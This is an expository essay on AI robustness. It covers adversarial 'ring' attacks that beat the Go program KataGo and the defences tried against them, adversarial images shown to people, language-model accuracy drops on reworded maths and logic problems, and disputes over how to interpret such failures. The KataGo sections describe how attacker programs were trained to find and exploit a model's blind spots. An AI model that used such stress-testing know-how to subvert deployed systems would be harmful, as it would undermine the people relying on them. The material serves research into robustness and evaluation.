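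*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a larger follow-up study, tested three defences. The first was Wu's, which by then had been running for well over a year. The second was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against the latest attacker and the attacker then trained against the new KataGo. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The researchers trained a new attacker against each defence.

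| Defence | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
| Ring positions in training (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

A 42% win rate against this defence is high for attackers far weaker than KataGo, since an equally strong player would win 50%. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could practically always defend against every one of their attacks, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

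The defences had some effect. The version of KataGo that came out of the arms race lost only a few percent of its games to the attackers it had trained against. A separately trained attacker, which used only 5% as much computing as the defender, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move but only 4% when it searched 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the institute that led the work, emphasises that new attacks took more computing to find than the original one. This is true of the attacks that still worked when KataGo searched deeply. The attack on the May 2024 version took 3,671 days of computing on one graphics chip, including the earlier training it built on, compared with 2,223 for the original. But the separately trained attacker, which deeper search mostly defeated, took only 1,401. The computing used to train KataGo had also nearly doubled by May 2024,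 so the successful attack on that version used about the same share of KataGo's training computing as the original attack had.

KataGo's defence against one ring carried over poorly to others. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which would hardly affect how a person responds. Wu's training also failed to prevent a different kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't take the attacker's stone back because the rules forbid repeating a position. An attacker using this "gift" won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, though deeper search mostly defeated the attack.

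A reader commenting on the forum post *Even superhuman Go AIs have surprising failure modes* compared such training to squeezing a balloon, since it only moved the weakness elsewhere, and suspected that the convolutional network was the cause. Wu similarly suggested that a network of this kind might learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns that fail on large groups. The transformer was a direct test of this idea, and it also lost to the ring. Its attacker used far more computing than the transformer had, so the 78% does not show that the attack takes little computing. However, the transformer also lost 2.5% of games at 512 positions per move to the original attacker, which had never played against it.

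Tseng and colleagues built a small position that the transformer badly misjudged. Black is winning, but the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning on average. When they swapped one stone to break the loop, that estimate fell to 1.7%. With about four times as much search, the transformer judged the original position correctly, giving White 6.5%. More search doesn't always fix such errors, though. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which KataGo had gone wrong while searching a million positions and let it search a billion, and it still chose a losing move every time.

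With convolution ruled out as the cause, self-play became a leading explanation, because a program that plays only against itself has little reason to explore shapes that neither side would normally build. With more self-play training, the transformer became stronger at ordinary Go but also more vulnerable to the ring. This is evidence against the idea that raising average performance will also fix the worst case.

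In 2024, another group combined convolution with a transformer. According to Tseng and colleagues, the hybrid was more robust than an ordinary network of similar size but still misjudged some ring positions. The main obstacle to a longer arms race was that finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a quicker method that searches for situations that expose a game-playing program's weaknesses without training an attacker. If something similar worked in Go, a defender could train against many more kinds of attack. Wu kept adding newly found positions to KataGo's training, so the win rates in the table may not hold for later versions.

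### Would people survive the same search?

The attack on KataGo needed a frozen copy of the program, unrestricted access to its network and an enormous number of games. Nobody can attack a person this way, because people learn between games and get tired, and no one can query a brain about millions of positions. Perhaps people look robust only because their weaknesses are much harder to search for.

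Vision researchers have tried to get round the problem by using machines to find misleading images and then showing them to people. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, chose alterations that fooled many different models, hoping these would carry over to human vision. The alterations influenced how people classified the pictures when time was short. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, likewise found that small alterations aimed at machines shift human choices.

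Human perception is therefore not immune. But influencing people's choices is a much weaker effect than making a network confidently label an elephant as a clock. Suppose an alteration raised the share of people who see a cat in an ambiguous picture from 50% to 55%. With enough participants, a researcher could be sure the effect was real, even though most people would have answered as before. A time limit also makes mistakes more likely, because people have little chance to look again.

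Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that fool networks, including nonsense patterns, and asked them to guess which label the machine had chosen. Across eight experiments and five sets of images, people picked the machine's label over the alternatives more often than expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that human and machine classification are related. This doesn't show that people are vulnerable to the same attack, because someone can guess that a computer would call a pattern of yellow and black stripes a school bus without mistaking it for one.

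Even the agreement may be weaker than it looked. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that it varied widely between people and between images. Participants seemed to make educated guesses from features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. Agreement fell nearly to chance after controls for the choice of images, the answers on offer and similar details. The experiments on people's own classifications are better evidence of a shared weakness.

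None of these experiments searched for people's weaknesses as thoroughly as one can search for a network's. The images came from attacks on machines, so they could easily miss whatever would fool a person most. Optical illusions and conjuring tricks suggest that people have many weaknesses to find. The claim that people are robust against every opponent is unproven, and the small effects in these studies can't settle it.

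Go avoids this problem because researchers can give people and programs the same trap and the same chance to learn from it. People may have other weaknesses, but they fix this one far more easily than KataGo does. A novice can understand the ring from a short explanation and then deal with it in any size or position. KataGo trained on many games that began from ring positions and still lost to new variants.

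### Is KataGo superhuman?

Most people who call KataGo superhuman mean that it would beat the best human players at ordinary Go, and the attacks don't refute that claim. Go players use Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives an expected result. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the KataGo from their arms race is rated 5,017 when it searches 4,096 positions per move, while the highest human rating on record in May 2024 was 3,877. Taken literally, the 1,140-point difference means that the highest-rated human would win about one game in 700. The exact figure is doubtful because the estimate rests on games between programs, with a few links to human ratings, but KataGo's lead is too large for this to change the conclusion that it is stronger than any human.

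The transformer's strength is less certain. It won two of three games against professionals, and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening. Early versions of KataGo had the same weakness, which Wu fixed by manually adding positions from that opening to its training.

KataGo is not superhuman if the word means that no person can beat it. Pelrine, who isn't one of the world's top players, won 14 games out of 15 against a version that should have beaten him easily. An Elo rating could not have predicted this, because it is a single number based on the assumption that a player who beats strong opponents will beat weak ones even more easily.

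The claim also fails if it means that KataGo judges every position at least as well as a competent human. Tseng and colleagues propose a test in which an all-knowing observer can have a person of ordinary skill take over from the program for a few moves. If that person would consistently and deliberately turn a loss into a win, the program is not "human-robust". All the defended programs failed this test, since an amateur could take over at the right moment and save the ring.

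A professional who studies openings with KataGo usually needs only the surviving claim, because nobody is steering those games towards a ring. The organiser of an open tournament with prize money would need a claim about the worst case, and the tested versions of KataGo don't support one.

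## Wrong answers when the same problem is reworded

Language models can also fail without an opponent, when somebody rewords a problem in a way that looks harmless. Anyone who can work out the cost of six pens at $2 each can do the same for seven rulers at $3 each, because the method is the same. So if researchers change the names, the numbers or some irrelevant detail, a model that has learned the method should score as well as before, apart from chance. This only holds if the new version is no harder, whereas seven rulers at $3.89 each would need the same method but harder arithmetic.

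A drop in the score has two main explanations. The first is recall, in which the model was trained on the original problem or a very similar one and reproduces the answer or the steps. Researchers call it contamination when a test's questions are in the training data. If recall is the cause, models should do better on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, and scores should drop the most for the models best able to reproduce the published text.

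The other explanation is ordinary distraction, in which the model has learned the method but extra material causes it to make mistakes. If so, its accuracy should hold steady on new questions but fall considerably when irrelevant sentences are added, and its wrong answers should use the irrelevant material. People should also be somewhat prone to the same mistakes.

### A fresh copy of the school test

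Many of the experiments start from GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021. By 2024 the best models scored above 95% on it, and one obvious possible explanation was that they were recalling answers from their training data.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. The new set, GSM1k, matches GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. When 19 annotators saw four GSM8K problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes, averaging 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. People did about equally well on both, although a sample of 14 is too small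 to rule out a difference in difficulty of several percent.

Models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families did worse on them in nearly every version and size. Models that were more likely to generate the old questions tended to drop further in score, as we would expect if they were recalling answers, but the link was moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36).

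The frontier models of the time lost little or no accuracy on the new problems. Their developers may have kept the test out of the training data, or the models may have learned school arithmetic well enough that having seen the questions made no difference. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a loss, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one model. Even models that had probably memorised part of the test could solve problems they hadn't seen. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them.

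### New numbers and five small kiwis

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study mostly by researchers at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which names and numbers are variables. Each template has conditions that keep the answer sensible, for example that a division comes out whole. The researchers generated 50 versions of each template and gave the resulting 5,000 problems to 25 models, together with eight solved examples and an instruction to think step by step.

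A further test used problems with an added sentence that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In the best-known example, the task is to work out how many kiwis Oliver has after he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday. The added detail is that five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average.

44 + 58 + (2 × 44) = 190

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both answered 185 because they subtracted the five small kiwis from Sunday's 88. The rest of their working was correct.

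| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 54.1% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesise that language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead try to replicate steps from their training data. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that memorised test questions could hardly explain most of Phi-3-mini's drop in accuracy. The model lost about 4 points when the names and numbers changed, which memorisation could explain. It lost another 63 when the irrelevant sentence was added, even though it could solve most of the problems with numbers it had not seen.

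The kiwi mistake looks more like distraction, because the models used the irrelevant number. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that this is a learned habit. A model can learn to turn every statement into a calculation if its training problems contain only information needed for the solution, much as the skin-cancer classifier learned to rely on rulers. In another problem, Liam buys school supplies that cost $291 at today's prices, and the text mentions that prices were 10% lower last year. The model o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

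Hints helped only some of the models. The team replaced the eight solved examples with eight versions of the same problem, without the irrelevant sentence. Several models' scores barely changed, although some weaker models improved a lot. Eight examples of other problems, each with a sentence to ignore, made no difference to Llama3-8B and slightly lowered Phi-3's score. A distracted person would probably have caught on by then, so the errors look more like a fixed habit than a passing lapse.

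Other versions of the test made the problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Cutting the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and adding a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. When problems had two such additions, Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 41.8%, while o1-preview's rose slightly, from 92.7% to 94.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpret the general decline as more evidence of pattern-matching. It is weaker evidence than the results on the kiwi problem, because these additions change the solution and anybody would make more mistakes on a longer problem.

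### How solid is the smaller drop?

The evidence that models lose accuracy when only names and numbers change is weaker than the evidence that they lose accuracy when irrelevant sentences are added. Most of the 25 models did better on the original problems than on the new versions, but all of them were tested on the same 100 originals. If those happened to be a little easier than their variants, nearly every model would appear to decline.

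The original problems were probably easier. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, found that the new versions contain larger numbers. They retested 20 of the models, all with publicly available parameters, using a statistical method that accounts for differences in difficulty between problems. The change in accuracy was statistically significant in only eight models, and in four of those it was no longer significant after they controlled for the size of the numbers.

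The remaining losses probably had different causes. Phi-2's loss disappeared when it wrote code to do the calculations, which suggests that it was bad at arithmetic. Gemma-2b's disappeared when the solved examples listed the given quantities first, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral were the only models for which Długosz and colleagues found no explanation other than patterns learned in training.

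A non-significant result doesn't rule out a drop. If a model gets 85% of 100 original problems right, the standard error is about 3.6 points, so a true loss of 4 points could easily go undetected. Długosz and colleagues also left out the problems with irrelevant sentences, where the losses are far too big to be due to chance.

After an earlier statistical critique, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that the drops in accuracy were not significant under their critics' assumptions. However, they argued that averages are the wrong measure, because a pupil who understands a problem will solve it again with different names, and one who doesn't will fail again. Gemma2-9b sometimes solved the original problem and then failed a version in which only the names had changed. This is a good reason to look at individual problems as well as averages, since flips from right to wrong and from wrong to right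 can cancel out, but it doesn't show what caused the flips.

### Newer models on the same kinds of change

All these results come from models of 2024 or earlier. In August 2026, *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* reported a new test built from the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, one of the models in the table above, showed a collapse in accuracy when the problems contained distracting material. Stronger models also stayed largely accurate when the problems were paraphrased or reformatted. In 2024, by contrast, another group lowered models' accuracy by over 30% just by reordering the statements in a problem.

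*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered mathematical problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by 3% on average for GPT-5.4 and by 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell much more for models with publicly available parameters, and some, including Qwen3, scored 0% on certain alterations. These severe failures occurred when the alterations distorted the form of the text, which would probably slow people down too. All the models handled word substitutions fairly well.

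Small models still do worse when a problem is reworded. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026) tested three models with four to eight billion parameters, and all of them scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. Training that focused on the logical relations in a problem reduced the drop. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% after this training, compared with 68.7% after ordinary training on worked solutions.

Frontier models' improvement is hard to interpret because the GSM-Symbolic templates and problems have been public since 2024. A model from 2026 may have trained on them or on thousands of imitations, so its high score may not reflect better reasoning. Researchers wrote GSM1k because they had the same concern about GSM8K scores.

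### Alice's brother's sisters

Models had trouble with an even simpler problem: "Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked leading models this question with different small numbers, at least 30 times for each version. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair of numbers and almost never with another. The pattern persisted when the prompt included an instruction to think carefully.

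The team then asked control questions about the same family, such as how many girls there are in total, which is also M + 1. The models answered these reliably, so they could read the text, do the addition and tell that Alice was a girl, but they had difficulty seeing the family from her brother's perspective.

Distraction doesn't explain this well. The number of brothers is irrelevant in every version, so it can't by itself explain success in one and failure in another. A wrong method could explain both, because it will sometimes give the right answer by luck. If Alice has four brothers and three sisters, for instance, repeating the number of brothers gives the right answer. A high score on a single version therefore proves little, and testers need to use several versions.

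Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before answering, did better on average. But the performance of o1-mini, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 still varied between versions that should have been equally hard. The paper appeared in January 2026, but these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can't infer from their results how the models of late 2026 would do.

Nezhurina and colleagues also showed that training can easily hide the weakness. After they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the problem, it went from solving almost none of the variations to doing well on all of them. They suspect that something similar happened with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after comparing its scores on versions published before and after its release. So a new model's success on a famous puzzle is weak evidence that it would solve an unpublished one of the same kind.

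### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

In the dispute over analogies, researchers also tested people on the changed problems, which they mostly did not do with the arithmetic tests. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat 57 students on most types of letter puzzle. In one such puzzle, "a b c d" becomes "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had an emergent ability to reason by analogy, without any training on the task.

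In *Response* (2023), Damian Hodel and Jevin West objected that GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles, so they changed the alphabet. In one of their puzzles the alphabet begins "x y l k w b f z t n", which makes "n" the letter after "t". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell changed the alphabet more systematically, moving 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters or replacing letters with symbols. They also tested 263 people recruited online.

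On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant when the alphabet changed, while the models' accuracy fell, most of all with symbols. Averaged over all alphabets, people scored 75.4%, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. On harder puzzles, the difference between people and models shrank because both did badly. With one added complication, such as a target in reverse order, people scored 35.8% and GPT-3 33.3%.

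The clearest result came from another of Webb's tests, a three-by-three grid of digits with one blank cell. The blank is always at the bottom right in the original test, but Lewis and Mitchell put it in a random position.

| | Blank at bottom right | Blank in random position | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5% | 77.1% | −5.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 81.0% | 47.7% | 33.3 points |

GPT-4 scored 9.5 points higher than people on the original problems, where the blank came last, but 29.4 points lower when the blank was moved. Its score therefore fell by 38.9 points more than theirs did, with each score based on at least 1,000 answers. When Lewis and Mitchell instead replaced the digits with symbols, neither people nor GPT-4 lost more than a couple of points. GPT-4 was thus robust to one change but not to another that looks just as trivial. Language models are trained to continue text, so the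 original version may have been unusually easy for them because a blank in the last position can be filled that way.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They attributed the errors on shuffled-alphabet puzzles to counting, arguing that the puzzles require converting letters into positions in a list and that language models are known to count badly. They let GPT-4 write and run code, which it used to look up the positions. It then solved 40 of 60 puzzles when the letters were neighbours and 30 of 60 when the rule skipped a letter. Its performance did not differ significantly from that of the 196 people who took the same kinds of puzzle. Without code, GPT-4 did significantly worse than people.

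Lewis and Mitchell replied that solving these puzzles requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that "b" is the sixth letter of a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 could name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet every time, and the previous one at least 97% of the time. Webb and colleagues also told GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, whereas the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length. The improvement may therefore have come as much from working through the puzzle as from better counting.

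Still, the reply weakens the idea that GPT-4 could only imitate puzzles from its training data. When the group repeated the test with a newly invented alphabet, GPT-4 scored nearly the same. Lewis and Mitchell are more convincing on a narrower claim, that GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less robust than people when the models had to answer immediately. Their study didn't test longer reasoning or models trained for it, so its figures don't describe current systems.

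### People stumble over rewording too

Rewording can lower human scores as well. In a third test, Lewis and Mitchell asked which of two stories was the better analogy to a source story. When they paraphrased the correct story so that it no longer matched the source story sentence by sentence, GPT-4 fell from 86% to 72% and people fell from 78% to 70%. GPT-4 lost about 6 points more, but with only 18 stories that difference could easily be chance. Swapping the order of the two answers affected only the model. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first and 13 when it came second, while people scored 78% either way.

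An older study, *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations* (2020), found something similar with puzzles about which noun a pronoun refers to. People still scored well above the models after the puzzles were reworded, but accuracy fell by about the same amount for both on average. Models' accuracy fell most after changes to single words, such as swapping a name or using a synonym, and people's fell most after changes to the whole sentence, such as adding a clause.

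There appears to be no human baseline for the kiwi problem and others like it. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested no people, but they say, plausibly, that a school pupil who understood the mathematics would not vary so much when only the names change. It is less clear that pupils would ignore the small kiwis, because nearly every number in their textbooks also has a use. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), an earlier study of models, cites research on how irrelevant information disrupts inattentive children's arithmetic. Nezhurina and colleagues call the question about Alice's brother easily solvable by humans. Most adults would surely get it with a moment's thought, but some may forget to count Alice if they answer at once.

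A human comparison would not be hard to arrange. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) tested 35 Ukrainian participants aged 13 to 18 on altered combinatorics problems. The researchers divided 125 problem statements among five groups of seven, with the kinds of variation evenly distributed, and used the top five people in each group to represent human experts. That selection suits a claim about experts, but a claim that models are less robust than ordinary pupils would need all 35 participants' results.

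### What a drop of a given size can show

Suppose a model solves 85% of the original problems and 80% of the changed ones, and the change makes no problem easier. Then at least 5 percentage points of the original score depended on something that the change removed. It could be a memorised answer, smaller numbers or a familiar layout, and the size of the drop doesn't show which. A critic who says that the model only recites its training data still has to explain how it solved 80% of the changed problems, which is harder if they were written after the model's training ended.

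A drop from 81% to 18% on adding one irrelevant sentence is much more damaging. It shows that the model's success on ordinary problems depended on the absence of irrelevant information, which real problems often contain. But it doesn't show that the model has no method for solving them. In the kiwi example, the models doubled Friday's number and added up the three days correctly, but misjudged what belonged in the sum. That is bad reasoning if reasoning includes deciding which facts are relevant, but the test is little evidence against the models' ability to carry out the right steps once those facts are clear.

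A stable score on one reworded test also doesn't necessarily show that a model is robust to other changes. GPT-4o scored almost the same on problems with new names and numbers as on the originals, but its score fell 32 points with the irrelevant sentences added.

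## When a failure shows a lack of ability and when it shows a flaw in the test

A model that fails when a problem contains irrelevant sentences may lack an ability, or the test may have stopped it from using one it has. Psychologists face the same question when an infant or an animal fails a task, and their methods for answering it work fairly well for machines too.

### Competence and performance

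In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, an underlying ability, from performance, which is what somebody shows of that ability on a given occasion. A native speaker who slips and says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Most readers get lost in "the mouse that the cat that the dog chased caught escaped", which breaks no rule of English but requires more working memory than they have.

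Babies drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that things fall. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) points out that they may just have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed infants puppet shows instead, the infants stared longer at an object that floated in the air than at one resting on a surface. They seem to have expected the floating object to fall, although their handling of toys gave no sign of this.

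Removing an obstacle can also confirm that an ability is missing. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, but possibly only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some signs and short phrases but never its grammar, which is much better evidence of a missing ability than a failure to speak would have been.

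*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition avoids the objection that a machine has no knowledge for a test to reveal. But without a limit on what counts as ideal, one could excuse any failure. The paper therefore discounts a demand of the test only if it lowers performance and is separate from the ability being tested. Noise during an arithmetic exam meets both criteria, but the lack of a calculator fails the second if the exam is meant to test calculation.

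### Fair comparisons

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, one of which is to give the machine human limits. People can't see many of the tiny alterations that fool image classifiers, but this may be because of limits in the eye rather than how the mind processes images. Elsayed and colleagues therefore passed pictures through a model of the retina before feeding them to their networks. Alterations could then make the networks call a cat a dog only by adding features that looked doglike to people too.

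Giving people the same limits as the machine can also help. Zhou and Firestone did this by making people choose a label for each nonsense pattern, as an image classifier must, since it can't answer that a picture is meaningless.

Sometimes a fair comparison needs different versions of a task for people and networks. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a critical size, when their accuracy drops sharply. Networks' accuracy declined gradually, but the patches had been selected through experiments on people. When Christina Funke and colleagues used a network to select the patches, its accuracy also dropped sharply, so the earlier result did not establish a basic difference in how people and networks recognise objects.

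Some failures remain after the test has been checked for such flaws. Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Blurred vision couldn't explain the result, people and networks chose between the same two answers, and even ducklings manage similar tasks. Firestone concludes that the difference is probably deep, at least for networks of this design.

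In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people beat language models at making verbs agree with distant subjects. In "the keys that the man near the doors holds are rusty", for example, "are" has to agree with "keys" despite the nouns in between. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had no introduction to the task. According to Millière and Rathkopf, Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with a few examples in the models' prompt, and the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had faced. A few examples could hardly have taught the models English grammar, so they probably just made the task clear.

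### Human standards applied to machines

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a model's failure always means a lack of competence, and their examples show several other causes. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank tested whether a model can tell "every child has studied" from "every child have studied" in two ways. They asked the model which sentence was better, and they checked which one it gave the higher probability. Models often did better when judged by probability, because answering a question about grammar is an extra task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with false-belief tests, which ask what somebody with mistaken information will think. A model that hasn't learned to answer in the required format may fail, even if its probabilities favour the right answer.

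A model may also fail because it has too little computing time. One experimental model refines its internal state over repeated rounds before it answers. It was given a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars because "the ___ were too big". After a few rounds it preferred "jars" for the gap, but after more rounds it preferred "glow sticks", the correct answer.

In other cases one process inside a network interferes with another. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network learning addition in which numbers wrap round after reaching a maximum, as on a clock. The network had already formed a general method, but memorised answers were still spoiling its results on new sums. Its scores rose once further training had removed the memorised answers.

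Another mistake, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. Ability depends on how widely the method works, so a network that adds correctly by an unfamiliar algorithm can add, but a table of memorised sums can't, because it is useless for any sum it doesn't contain.

Critics may also overrate people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this anthropofabulation. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he argues that researchers have examined machines' scores far more sceptically than the human scores they are compared with. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar tests on which critics expect near-perfect accuracy from a model but excuse a person's mistakes as slips.

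None of this shows that a failing model has a hidden ability. Anyone who blames the test for a failure should be able to name the obstacle, remove it and show that the model then succeeds, as Lampinen did.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 a group at Apple started the best-known dispute of this kind. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave reasoning models four puzzles whose size, N, they could increase while the rules stayed the same:

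- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves N disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2^N − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, N red and N blue checkers change places along a line with one empty space. This takes (N + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents cross in a small boat. No actor may be with somebody else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.
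- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of N blocks into a given order.

The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, each paired with a version that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each model made 25 attempts at each size and could write up to 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

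On the smallest puzzles, the versions without long reasoning did as well as those with it, or better. Reasoning helped on medium ones, and beyond a certain size both versions scored close to zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks and almost never with eight. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although most were well short of their length limit. Putting a solution method in the prompt barely helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

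### Output limits and impossible crossings

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus, blames the test. Its weakest argument is that the solutions were too long for the models to output. At about ten tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes some 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, while one for 13 disks takes 82,000 and doesn't. The models' performance collapsed well before 13 disks, as the corrected version of the reply acknowledges. That version argues instead that models stop early, and cites one that broke off its list of moves to avoid making the answer too long. Stopping early would explain an unfinished list, but not the illegal moves that the models typically began making around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

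The reply was right about River Crossing. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the original study had marked models wrong on unsolvable cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports the same limit. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from a revised version, along with Tower of Hanoi cases with more than 12 disks. Their main result on River Crossing still holds, because the models mostly failed from three pairs upwards, and three pairs can cross in 11 moves.

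Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy in a small number of trials. Such programs are standard exercises, so the models may have memorised one. Even so, the result fits the Apple group's finding that giving models the method didn't help. On the Tower of Hanoi, at least, the models seem to have had trouble carrying out a method rather than finding one.

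The finding is less convincing for Checker Jumping. That prompt described a trial-and-error search that tries every legal move and backs out of dead ends. Carrying out the search takes far more work than following a list of moves, so a model could fail at it for the same reasons as before.

Lawsen later called the reply a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus cited this admission to defend the Apple study against enthusiasts who had taken the reply as a refutation. The reply does contain errors, but it was correct that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles were impossible to solve.

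The researcher Lawrence Chan raised a different objection, also reported by The Decoder. Chatbots usually come with tools such as a code interpreter, so he questioned judging the model without them. Shojaee and colleagues compare this to a student asking to use software in an integration exam, when the teacher already knows the answers and is testing the student's understanding. Each side is right about a different claim. A customer who needs the puzzle solved should test the model with its tools, but a claim about what the model can work out unaided requires a test without them.

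### Many small errors or one large failure?

A sudden collapse can come from a steady rate of small mistakes. Suppose a model gets each move in the Tower of Hanoi right 99% of the time, independently of the others:

| Disks | Moves needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

In this example, mistakes at eight disks have the same cause as mistakes with fewer disks. If the solution is long enough, the first mistake comes after about 100 moves on average, regardless of the number of disks. Early mistakes in a long solution are therefore not evidence against this explanation.

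The actual collapse was steeper than a constant error rate would produce. A model that solves the five-disk puzzle 94% of the time makes a mistake on about one move in 500, and at that rate it would solve the eight-disk puzzle 60% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on eight disks was near zero. Its mistakes must have become more frequent in larger puzzles, and it sometimes made its first mistake earlier in the solution with 12 disks than with 10.

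Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether chance caused the failures. Language models normally pick each token partly at random, so the group made DeepSeek-R1 always pick the most probable one. It then collapsed at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out chance as the main cause, but a model can still make many small mistakes without random selection.

Later studies mostly support the idea that models have learned the right procedure but carry it out inconsistently. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asked models for the opening moves of a ten-disk puzzle, with the disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy collapsed again as the required number of moves grew, and the pattern fitted a mathematical model in which small errors accumulate. This makes accumulated error a plausible explanation but does not rule out others.

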